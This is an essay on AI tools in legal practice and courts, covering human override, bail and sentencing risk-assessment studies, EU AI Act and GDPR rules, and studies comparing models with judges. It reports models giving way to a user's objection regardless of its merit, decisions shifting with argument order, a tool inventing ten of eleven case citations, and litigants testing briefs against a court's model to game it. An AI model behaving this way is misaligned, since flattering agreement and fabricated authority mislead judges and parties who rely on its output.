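The other side can point out that a legal outcome sometimes depends on the actual reason for a decision. An employer with a good reason to dismiss someone, such as repeated lateness, can still lose a racial discrimination claim if race was the real reason. Doshi-Velez and colleagues themselves define a useful explanation as one that lets an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output. A valid justification can't do that, because in a close case good reasons exist for either result. A judge also sits in public, must withdraw from a case in which she has an interest, and can bias only the cases she hears, whereas a hidden bias in a widely used model could affect every court that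 relies on it.

The case for tracing a tool's reasoning is stronger when software scores or ranks people than when a lawyer uses it for research. A lawyer who has checked that the appeal deadline is 60 days doesn't also need to know how the model reached that answer. But a defendant with a high risk score needs to know whether her race or postcode raised it, and a well-written explanation about her previous convictions won't tell her.

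Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect an explanation to show, among other things, whether changing a factor would have changed the decision. A defendant may not need the model's own account to find this out. Her expert can run her file through the program repeatedly, changing only the postcode, whereas a judge cannot rehear the same case with a different defendant and no memory of the first hearing. This test can miss an influence that works through several related facts at once, and her expert can run it only if the court or the vendor provides access to the program.

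## When the power to override is real

An expert may find that a defendant's postcode raised her risk score, but this helps the defendant only if the judge can depart from the score. Nearly every legal AI tool lets its user reject the output, but a clerk who must finish 90 files by five o'clock, and whose manager queries every rejection, may still have little control.

### What a reviewer needs besides a button

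People who write about oversight broadly agree on six conditions for a real power to override. The reviewer needs enough time, a manageable number of cases, the competence to judge the output, the information to test it, the authority to change it, and the freedom to disagree with the tool without suffering for it. A firm or court could measure all six.

| Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Time | Minutes the reviewer spends on a file, compared with the minutes a careful colleague needs |
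| Competence | Share of planted errors the reviewer finds in test files |
| Authority | Whether an override needs anyone's permission, and how often a supervisor reverses it |
| Information | Whether the reviewer can open the source of each fact, and how often they do |
| Manageable volume | Whether the reviewer finds fewer planted errors at the end of the day than at the start |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Whether people who override more get worse appraisals or work longer hours |

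The research attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes to review a 55-page debt file. They have time to follow a link to a payment date but not to read the file, so their practical ability to override the Default Assistant depends partly on how good its links are. Four minutes is too short to catch an error that no link leads to, such as a payment record the tool never found, whatever authority the attorney has.

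Software often makes it slightly more work to reject a recommendation than to accept it. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a typed explanation, a clerk who disagrees 20 times a day has to work longer than one who never does. The explanation is worth having because it helps whoever handles the case next. Courts could keep requiring it and reduce the imbalance by also asking clerks to explain a random sample of acceptances.

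Managers can also misuse the measurements. A manager who thinks a low override rate shows laziness may set a minimum rate, and clerks can meet a 5% minimum by rejecting one recommendation in 20 at random.

### Overrides also have to be right

Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 90 are right. A reviewer corrects eight of the ten wrong ones, but also overturns nine of the 90 right ones. The court ends up with 81 + 8 = 89 right decisions, one fewer than without the review.

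This reviewer's override rate is 17%, but that figure doesn't show how many of the final decisions are right. Another reviewer with the same rate could leave the court with as few as 73 right decisions, by overturning 17 right recommendations, or as many as 93, by overturning all ten wrong ones and seven right ones. When there are only two possible answers, overriding raises the number of right decisions only if more than half of the overrides are correct, and only eight of this reviewer's 17 were.

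The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve results by overriding it. If 980 of 1,000 recommendations are right, a reviewer who corrects 16 of the 20 errors but overturns 17 of the right recommendations, fewer than one in 50, introduces more errors than they fix.

Counting right decisions treats every mistake as equally bad, but in law they rarely are. Suppose all 100 recommendations were to enter judgment against a debtor. With no review, ten debtors would lose cases they should have won. With the first reviewer, only two would, but nine creditors would have to prove sound claims again. Many judges would gladly accept 89 right decisions instead of 90 to spare eight debtors a wrong judgment. A court therefore has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other before it can call a reviewer good or bad.

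The organisation using the tool also has to find out which overrides were right. The best way is to have a second person decide a random sample of cases afresh, without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the tool, because those cases would contain any tool errors the reviewer missed.

### Bail hearings in Dane County

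Most of the evidence on how judges override a machine comes from studies of risk assessment tools, because researchers can later check whether a released defendant came back to court. The most rigorous study is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai and colleagues analysed it in 2023, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a slightly updated version of the data.

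The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. In each of 1,891 cases, the researchers randomly chose whether the judge would see the assessment.

Seeing the tool's recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from about two points to nearly ten. Judges who saw the recommendation followed it in 75.5% of cases and overrode it in the rest. When judges did not see it, their decisions still matched it in 69.9% of cases, so most of the agreement came from judges and the formula independently reaching the same answer.

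When judges overrode the tool, they were usually more lenient than it was. In 162 of the 232 overrides, the judge released someone for whom the tool had recommended cash bail. Showing judges the recommendation made them more likely to set cash bail when the tool advised it (52% of the time, compared with 43% when they weren't shown it), but also more likely to release people when it advised release. These effects cancelled out, so judges set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the tool.

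Judging whether the decisions got better is harder, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it. Randomisation partly solves this problem. Chance decided which hearings had the tool, so the hearings with and without it should include about the same share of people who would miss court if released. If fewer released people miss court in one set of hearings, the judges in that set must have given cash bail to more of the people who would have missed court. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference between the error rates with and without the tool, but not either rate itself.

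Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in how many mistakes judges made with and without the tool. Following the formula in every case would have been worse than leaving judges to decide, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. This was true for predicting both missed court dates and new violent crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

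On these measures, the judges' overrides did more good than harm, since judges who sometimes rejected the advice did better than the advice alone. But they would have done about as well without the advice, so the tool added little. These findings are from interim data in one county, and a trial of this size could miss a small improvement.

### Sentencing in Virginia, and who overrides well

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool meant to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened to sentences and reoffending afterwards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review that study alongside the Dane County trial and other research on risk assessment.

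Virginia's judges overrode the tool often, and its influence shrank over the years. Age, marital status and employment were linked to more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, while black offenders tended to get longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimated by simulation that if judges had always followed the tool's advice to divert offenders from prison, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which may be wrong if judges imprisoned some of them for good reasons that the score did not include.

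A judge may depart from a risk score for reasons unrelated to prediction. She may give a 19-year-old a short sentence even though she expects him to reoffend, because she thinks his age makes him less to blame. Sentencing involves punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so a researcher who counts only reoffending will record some sound legal decisions as errors. Bail decisions are easier to study where the law requires judges to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest.

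Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm and had information it lacked. Some did better than the algorithm and appear to have used that information well. They were much less likely than other judges to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who were charged with violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

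Whether overrides help also depends on the quality of the tool. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) built a more sophisticated algorithm than those most courts use and found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Judges tended to give too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk defendants charged with minor offences. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. In Dane County, by contrast, always following the court's tool would have made decisions worse. A court therefore can't know whether it wants more or fewer overrides until it has tested its tool against its own judges.

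Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that, overall, risk assessment tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. A review they cite found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending across 22 studies, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made participants more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm alone.

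They also conclude that there is no sign so far of judges relying too much on these tools. They report that judges who saw the Dane County tool followed it 70% of the time, but that is the rate at which judges matched it without seeing it. The correct figure is about 75%, which doesn't change their conclusion.

### Following advice that fits what one already thinks

Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's expectations and rejecting it when it doesn't. Unlike automation bias, it does not favour the machine's advice in general. A reviewer who adheres selectively may look independent because they override often and can explain why.

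In a hypothetical housing court, a tool recommends that the tenant win 50 cases and the landlord win the other 50. It is right in 45 of each. A clerk who believes that tenants usually make up their defences accepts every recommendation for a landlord and rejects ten correct ones for tenants. The clerk's override rate is a respectable 10%, but the overrides raise the number of tenants who wrongly lose from five to 15, while the number of landlords who wrongly lose stays at five.

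Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against an out-group may explain the departures in Virginia that gave black offenders longer sentences. The data are not enough to test this, because judges also saw things about each offender that the researchers did not. In Dane County, judges moved towards the tool's recommendation both when it was cash bail and when it was release. This suggests they did not follow only the lenient advice, but it does not show how they treated different groups of defendants.

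A court can test for selective adherence more directly by giving clerks pairs of practice files that contain the same recommendation and differ only in one party's name, address or occupation. If clerks override the recommendation more often for one version, something other than the merits is affecting their decisions. The test also works for law firms, where a partner might readily accept an AI memo that supports the client's claim but spend two hours looking for faults in one that doesn't.

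A tool that displays evidence for and against a claim can encourage selective reading, since a lawyer who wants the claim to succeed may read the supporting evidence and skim the opposing evidence. Miller's evaluative AI gives her evidence to test her view against, but she still has to be willing to use it.

### From risk scores to written drafts

Judges' low reliance on risk scores is weak evidence that lawyers will resist an AI-written memo. A bail judge hears from the prosecution and the defence and can form her own view before or alongside the score. A lawyer who opens a finished memo on an unfamiliar subject may have no view of her own to compare it with. The judge can override the score by announcing a different decision, but the lawyer may have to spend an afternoon rewriting the memo.

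Judges also have better reason to distrust the scores. Most of the tools in use are simple statistical formulas. A review of six pretrial tools, including the one in Dane County, found that they scored a person who would offend or miss court higher than one who wouldn't between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When a language model answers most legal questions correctly and in confident prose, its answers are much more tempting to accept, even when they are wrong, as the experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests.

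Law firms could usefully copy the design of the Dane County trial. A firm could hide the tool's conclusion in a random selection of matters, have the lawyer reach one unaided, and compare how often lawyers agree with the tool when they can and can't see its conclusion. If agreement is 90% in both cases, the tool is probably having little effect on their conclusions. If agreement is 60% when the conclusion is hidden and 90% when it is shown, the tool is changing a lot of advice, and the firm should find out whether the changes are improvements. In a study of legal memos, experienced lawyers would need to grade the answers, because later events rarely show whether legal advice was right.

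### Which justice tools count as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires several of the conditions for real override, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts, and similar tools for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A separate entry under law enforcement covers tools that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending, so a score like Dane County's would probably also be high-risk under the Act.

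In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, the European Commission reads the first entry as covering systems that help with either research or application. A system can avoid high-risk classification if it performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares for a later assessment or improves work a person has already finished, provided that it does not profile people.

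| Tool used by a court | The Commission's draft position |
|---|---|
| Drafts judgments, including small claims and payment orders | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts of a case and suggests which precedents apply | High-risk |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk, even if staff review the recommendation |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Improves the style of a judgment the judge has written | Exempt |
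| Points out facts in the file that a judge's draft does not address | Exempt, if it does not suggest an answer |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside the entry |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside the entry |
| Tells the public about deadlines and documents | Outside the entry |

On this reading, the Default Assistant would be high-risk if a European court used it, because it applies legal requirements to the facts of each file. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator would be too, since its awards bind the parties. The association's Resolution Simulator would probably not be, because its decisions are not binding.

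The Commission is too lenient on tools that produce chronologies, reasoning that they organise material without evaluating it. A timeline selects evidence just as a summary does, and a judge who works from it may never learn of a meeting it leaves out. The Commission's position on public chatbots is similarly weak, because a wrong deadline can do harm. However, the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and neither tool is intended to help a judge decide.

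The European Commission states that human involvement does not change what an AI system is for, and that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring such involvement. What the person does can matter only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. Developers also cannot avoid the classification by splitting a system that drafts judgments into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission assesses the parts together, including linked AI agents. European law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and providing it does not excuse a company from its other duties.

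Most law-firm tools fall outside the entry because lawyers act for their clients, not on behalf of a court. The Commission therefore excludes systems intended for the parties and their representatives, even a tool that writes the brief a judge will read. The same research software could be high-risk when a company sells it to courts but not when it sells it to solicitors. An expert's software may be covered if the court appointed the expert, but not if one of the parties did.

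The guidelines are a draft and do not bind courts. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

### What Articles 12 to 14 require

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that the provider and the court can spot risks and monitor how it works. A court that uses the system must normally keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which may be too short for a case that goes to appeal. Article 12 does not specifically require a record of each override, but a court will need one if it wants to know how well its judges use the tool.

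Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the oversight measures it needs. A court should therefore receive an error rate from the provider, which Williams finds missing for law firms. But an overall error rate may not show how the tool performs on a particular type of case, such as debt claims against people without lawyers.

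Article 14 is about human oversight. Providers must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
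- stop the system safely.

This is much closer to human-centred design than to a bare checkpoint, because it makes the developer responsible for making oversight possible. Article 26 also requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act explicitly addresses competence, authority and information. It sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per file, although "support" could reasonably include enough time, and it does not expressly protect a reviewer who often disagrees with the tool. It also does not require a court to show that its overseers catch errors, whereas Green's proposal would require that evidence before a court adopted the tool. The gap matters because In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports limited evidence that human oversight reduces the risks of AI but strong evidence that it makes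 people more willing to adopt AI.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, including those for courts and arbitration. The legislators attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

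For systems already on the market by then, the duties will apply only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A court's drafting tool that went on sale in 2026 may therefore not have to meet Articles 12 to 14 until August 2030.

A private arbitration body is not normally a public authority, so its existing tool could stay outside the duties indefinitely unless someone significantly redesigns it. The exception also covers later copies of the same model. This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027, but they may not benefit for long, because language models change so quickly that a tool with an unchanged design would be badly out of date by 2030.

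Article 4 of the EU AI Act already applies to law firms as well as courts. It requires organisations that provide or use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The European Parliament and Council softened this duty in July 2026, so organisations no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of understanding. A firm could probably comply by running a good course, even if some of its lawyers learned little from it.

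### Whether judges can be the overseers

Banks concludes that the judges who use a tool can't do all the work of overseeing it alone. Courts may want to name them as its overseers to meet the Act's requirements, because they already read the output and clearly have the authority to reject it. Under this arrangement, judges review each output and choose whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. After considering judges' professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases, Banks proposes a different way to involve them in oversight.

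One difficulty is that an individual judge may see too few of a tool's recommendations to notice that it has got worse. Suppose an update doubles the tool's error rate from 5% to 10%. A judge who uses it 20 times a month goes from one wrong recommendation to two, and probably wouldn't suspect a change even if she caught both. A court whose judges use it 1,000 times a month goes from 50 wrong recommendations to 100. Somebody who checks a sample from the whole court has a good chance of noticing the increase, and can ask the provider what changed.

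Legal training doesn't prepare judges to oversee software either. A judge knows how to test an argument, but oversight also means reading error statistics, checking whether mistakes fall on one group and deciding when to switch the system off. Her duty is to decide the case in front of her fairly. If she also has to monitor the software, she has less time for the parties, and she may become defensive about a tool she has used in hundreds of judgments.

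*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) likewise argues against leaving oversight to judges alone, because they may not fully control the tools they use. It recommends dedicated oversight bodies that deal with both the tools' design and the review of their output. A judge could then keep the power to reject any recommendation in her own case, while the oversight body tested the tool, looked for patterns across cases and dealt with the provider.

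An oversight body could threaten judicial independence. If a ministry runs it and can see that one judge rejects the tool's advice three times as often as her colleagues, she may reasonably fear for her next promotion, and then she is not free to override the tool. The judiciary could run the body itself and give it figures on the tool without the names of individual judges. Pooled figures would make it harder to find a judge who accepts all the tool's advice, so training and anonymous test files would have to make up for some of that loss.

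## Who should make the final determination

Giving a judge the practical freedom to reject a tool's advice doesn't settle whether a person should decide the matter. Of the three positions, only separation would openly give some decisions to machines. The disagreement matters most where the tool is more accurate than the person.

### What the client, the lawyer and the judge each decide

Who makes the final determination depends on what is being decided. Under the ABA's Model Rule 1.2, the client sets the objectives of the case, and the lawyer must consult the client about how to pursue them. Only the client can decide whether to settle or, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify. The lawyer decides what to advise and what to file, and the judge or arbitrator decides the dispute.

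Suppose a landlord offers a tenant £4,000 to drop a claim. Her solicitor's AI tool values the claim at £5,200, after allowing for costs and the risk of losing. She takes the £4,000 because she is moving abroad and wants the matter finished. Even if the tool's estimate is accurate, she hasn't made a mistake, because only she knows how much finishing the matter now is worth to her. A better tool would give her better information, but that wouldn't justify letting it choose for her.

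A lawyer's decision about a filing is different because it can be wrong whatever the lawyer wants, and the lawyer has to answer for it. A judge's decision binds a losing party who did not choose her, so she needs the state's authority as well as a sound answer. An arbitrator's authority comes mostly from the parties' agreement, which gives them more room to accept a machine. The law professor Eric Posner raised the prospect that AI will first take hold in private adjudication, in a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

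A system can therefore have the wrong human in the loop. If an AI agent negotiates with the landlord by email and the solicitor approves its message accepting £4,000, the tenant still hasn't approved the settlement. The agent should wait for the tenant's answer before sending the message.

### When the law treats a human decision as the machine's

Under European data protection law, a decision can count as automated even when a person formally made it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person still has the right to obtain human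 intervention, to give their own view and to contest the result.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) on how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA is a German credit agency, and a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

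The same reasoning could apply to a tool that recommends outcomes in debt cases, if clerks almost always follow it. It would rarely apply to legal research, such as a memo on the law of leases, because Article 22 is about decisions that software bases on someone's personal data. Criminal courts come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

The Court set no threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement with a tool is a poor guide to how much people rely on it. Judges in Dane County usually agreed with the bail formula, but they did so almost as often when they couldn't see its recommendation. To find out whether people draw strongly on a tool, a court would have to compare the decisions they make with it and without it.

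In February 2025 the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what explanation the affected person can demand. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

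The words "actually applied" call for a faithful explanation, not merely a plausible one. A company could comply by changing one fact at a time, rerunning the program and reporting the results, but not by having a language model write persuasive reasons afterwards. The first method also produces the kind of explanation a customer can most easily use.

The UK has loosened its version of the rule on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most of them, with safeguards, and treats a decision as solely automated when no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. Lawyers will dispute what "meaningful" requires, but it at least requires more than clicking to approve.

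### GPT-5 and the 61 federal judges

The argument for letting machines decide is that they may apply the law more accurately. The most striking evidence for this builds on an experiment in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024), in which 61 US federal judges decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied in a fictional car accident case.

Klerman and Spamann gave each judge realistic materials and 50 minutes to decide an accident case. They varied whether the judge supposedly sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, where the accident happened, where the parties lived, and which party was more sympathetic. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. South Dakota uses a looser standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, usually the state where both parties live. The study found at best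 weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same case to language models. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time. The judges were right 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, as the original researchers did, but they acknowledge that a judge who departs from a standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. This matters for the South Dakota cases, where judges who were supposed to apply the looser standard tended to choose the law of the accident's location anyway, according to the original researchers' summary, which Lutzi (2023) posted on a conflict-of-laws blog. That is probably a mistake about South Dakota law, but a more respectable one than ignoring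 a clear rule.

There are other reasons not to conclude that GPT-5 is a better judge. Real judges usually get help with such technical questions from a clerk and from opposing lawyers, who point out each other's errors. The original study was public before GPT-5's release, so the model may have seen the answer in training, although the two doctrines are well known and a good model could have answered correctly without having seen it. The experiment also supplied settled facts, whereas much of a trial judge's work is deciding which witness to believe. Finally, the question was not very hard for a model, and even the best 2026 models fall short on nearly half of Vals AI's harder research questions.

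But dismissing the result would be just as wrong. The question had a correct answer, half of a group of experienced judges missed it, and someone's damages could have depended on it.

The other much-quoted result is about teaching. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a Stanford-led study published in May 2026, professors from 14 US law schools wrote and answered 40 questions like those first-year contracts students ask. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered the same questions. The professors then compared the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Across nearly 3,000 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer 75% of the time, according to the ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. They flagged about 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with about 12% of their colleagues' answers.

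beSpacific's *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* reports that the professors picked the answer that would most benefit a student. No answer key defined a correct answer. Professors can prefer a clear, patient explanation of both sides of a doctrine even if it doesn't decide between them, but a judge has to decide. The study is good evidence that models explain basic contract law well by experts' standards, but it has little bearing on who should decide a contract dispute.

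### When a judge departs from the rule

A judge may be right to depart from a rule, because the people who wrote it could not foresee every case. Suppose a statute bars compensation for any driver who leaves the scene of an accident before the police arrive, and an ambulance takes an unconscious driver away. Almost any judge would find a way to let her claim. A current model probably would too, since courts have long read statutes to avoid absurd results and the model has learned from their opinions. The harder cases are those where a judge responds to something the law does not recognise at all.

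Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave judges an appeal in a war crimes case and varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the facts about the defendant. The rates at which the judges upheld the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found that its decisions followed the precedent and were not affected by the sympathetic facts.

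Posner does not think this counts in the machine's favour. Law students also apply the law rigidly in such experiments, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges.

That is a fair point about how judges behave, but it doesn't yet justify the behaviour. The judges' written reasons in the war crimes case never mentioned the defendant's character. If a judge shows mercy and writes down why, a higher court can correct her, and later judges can turn her reason into an exception. If she hides that reason behind a discussion of precedent, the losing side has nothing to appeal against, and the next sympathetic defendant can't rely on it. The car accident case gives even less support to the idea that departures are wise, because the researchers found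 no bias towards the more sympathetic party, though they did find some towards plaintiffs.

Developers could instruct a model to give fairness more weight, but someone would have to choose how much. That choice would apply to every case the model decided, whereas an unusually merciful judge affects only the cases she hears.

### How AI judges respond to a better advocate

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, simulated two lawyers arguing against each other before a model, which neither of Posner's experiments did. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so competent experts had disagreed about the answer. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for each side. Each of 20 judge set-ups, built from late-2025 models, then received the facts,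 the legal question and one argument from each side.

The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each should have won half its contests if the quality of the argument made no difference. The judge's persuadability is how far the results departed from that. If two advocates met n times and won m₁ and m₂ contests, it was |m₁ − m₂| / 2n. A score of 0 means the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won.

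Every judge model could be persuaded to some extent. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. With the large commercial models, the range was about 60% to 63%, but it was 66% to 79% when the strongest advocate faced the weakest.

Some of this is what a good judge should do, because a judge who can't be moved by argument isn't giving the parties a hearing, and a stronger advocate may have found a better legal point. When Suttle and Lillis had the same advocate model argue against itself, the version that had seen a summary of the real arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin, so legal content had some effect. The contest had no human judges, so it can't show whether people are swayed more or less.

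A low persuadability score isn't always a good sign either. GPT-5-nano, a small model run on its lowest reasoning setting, had the lowest average score of all. But its decision changed in 58% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two arguments, so it seems to have been choosing more or less at random.

The larger commercial models changed their decisions in 11% to 18% of cases after the swap. Suttle and Lillis treat this as an effect of order, but for some models it may be ordinary inconsistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro, when given no arguments, departed from its usual answer in 8% to 11% of runs, so two identical requests would produce different answers at least that often. That is close to the 11% of decisions it changed after the swap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its usual answer in only 3% to 5% of runs but changed its decision in 16% to 18% of cases after the swap, so order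 probably did affect its decisions. Under either explanation, a party could lose for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case.

Another of their tests is relevant to judges who only consult a tool. When the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 an argument against its earlier answer, it switched sides 11% to 18% of the time. When they also showed it that earlier answer, as in an ordinary conversation, it switched 55% to 66% of the time. GPT-5.1 did not have this weakness. A judge who types an objection into some tools may therefore get agreement regardless of the objection's merit, and could mistake that agreement for confirmation.

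A party can also test its arguments on a model before filing, which it cannot do with a judge. If a court announced which model it used, a wealthy company could run a thousand drafts of its brief through the same model and file the one that won most often. Its opponent could do the same only if it had the money and knew how.

### Accuracy and authority

A court's authority comes from a public process that appoints judges, lets parties challenge them for bias, requires them to give reasons and allows appeals. Legal knowledge doesn't confer that authority. A scholar in the public gallery may know the law better than the judge, but her opinion doesn't bind the parties. A model's accuracy doesn't confer it either. Whoever controls the model, whether the government or a software company, may also one day be a party to a case before it.

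Posner gives three reasons for doubting that AI will replace judges. The strongest is that courts belong to a complicated set of institutions. A trial judge can be overruled, responds to what other courts are doing, and develops a reputation that lawyers know how to use. Software fits into that structure only if somebody designs a role for it. Another reason is that models can't reliably explain their own decisions. This is true, but the war crimes experiment suggests that judges can't either. The remaining reason is that models learn the official account of law without learning how it works in practice. That also counts in favour of AI, since many litigants would prefer the official account.

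A legislature could authorise software to decide a class of claims, publish the software's error rates, make an official answerable for them and give the loser an appeal to a judge. This would be more accountable than having a clerk approve 90 recommendations a day and calling the results human decisions. The argument from legitimacy therefore rules out letting machines decide without acknowledging it, but leaves open whether a democracy could publicly choose to let them.

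### What judges do and what courts allow

Few judges report using AI for decisions. In the survey of federal judges by Jaitley and colleagues, most respondents had used AI in their work, but of the 110 who answered a question about uses, only five said they used it to inform decisions and two to make them. Only two used it to draft documents that go on the court file.

Judges' reports of their own AI use are not very precise. In the survey, 51% said they didn't use AI in their work, but 15 of those judges had just reported using one of the tools listed in the same question. Only six appeal judges replied, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the courts that settle contested law. A third of judges allow their staff to use AI, 38% prohibit or discourage it, and 24% have no official policy. One judge wrote that a law clerk, out of curiosity, had asked an AI tool for a memo she had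 already written. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the tool's version were fake.

Judge Xavier Rodriguez, who co-wrote the survey, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided a case in an area of law he knows well. He still makes the decision himself, but judges sometimes change their minds when they write out their reasons and find that they don't work. They are less likely to notice this when they read a fluent draft.

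Several courts adopted rules in 2025 that reserve the decision to a person, though the rules differ in what they allow. In India, the Kerala High Court's policy of July 2025 forbids district court judges from using AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment. They may use only approved tools, and must record each use and how a person verified the output. Brazil's National Council of Justice, in a resolution of March 2025, forbids AI from deciding cases autonomously but lets judges use it with proper review, and holds them fully responsible. Kerala's rule is close to separation and Brazil's is close to required approval. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, from July 2025, cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases. A recital to the EU's AI Act states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity".

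Binding rules are harder to agree on. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that US officials are moving towards shelving a prominent rulemaking project after complaints about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. A rule about who makes the final decision would also depend on that definition. If "AI" includes the ranking of search results, judges who do research online have been using it to decide cases for years.

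### Clear rules, contested standards and discretion

Whether a person should still make the final decision when a tool is more accurate depends largely on the type of question. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) describes a related project to identify the parts of a court's work where high-performing models could be used without denying anyone due process.

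The argument for having a human decide every case is weak when the facts are agreed and the rule is firm, as with an appeal deadline. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed government agencies, though not courts, to make fully automated decisions if a statute permits them and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

The person can then hear appeals instead of making the first decision. Suppose clerks get 300 of 10,000 deadline questions wrong, and a tool gets 100 wrong. The tool makes the first decision, and anyone can appeal to a judge. If 60 of the 100 people with wrong results appeal and the judge corrects 50 of them, 50 errors remain. If another 400 people appeal correct results and the judge wrongly reverses ten, the total is 60 errors, a fifth of the clerks' total.

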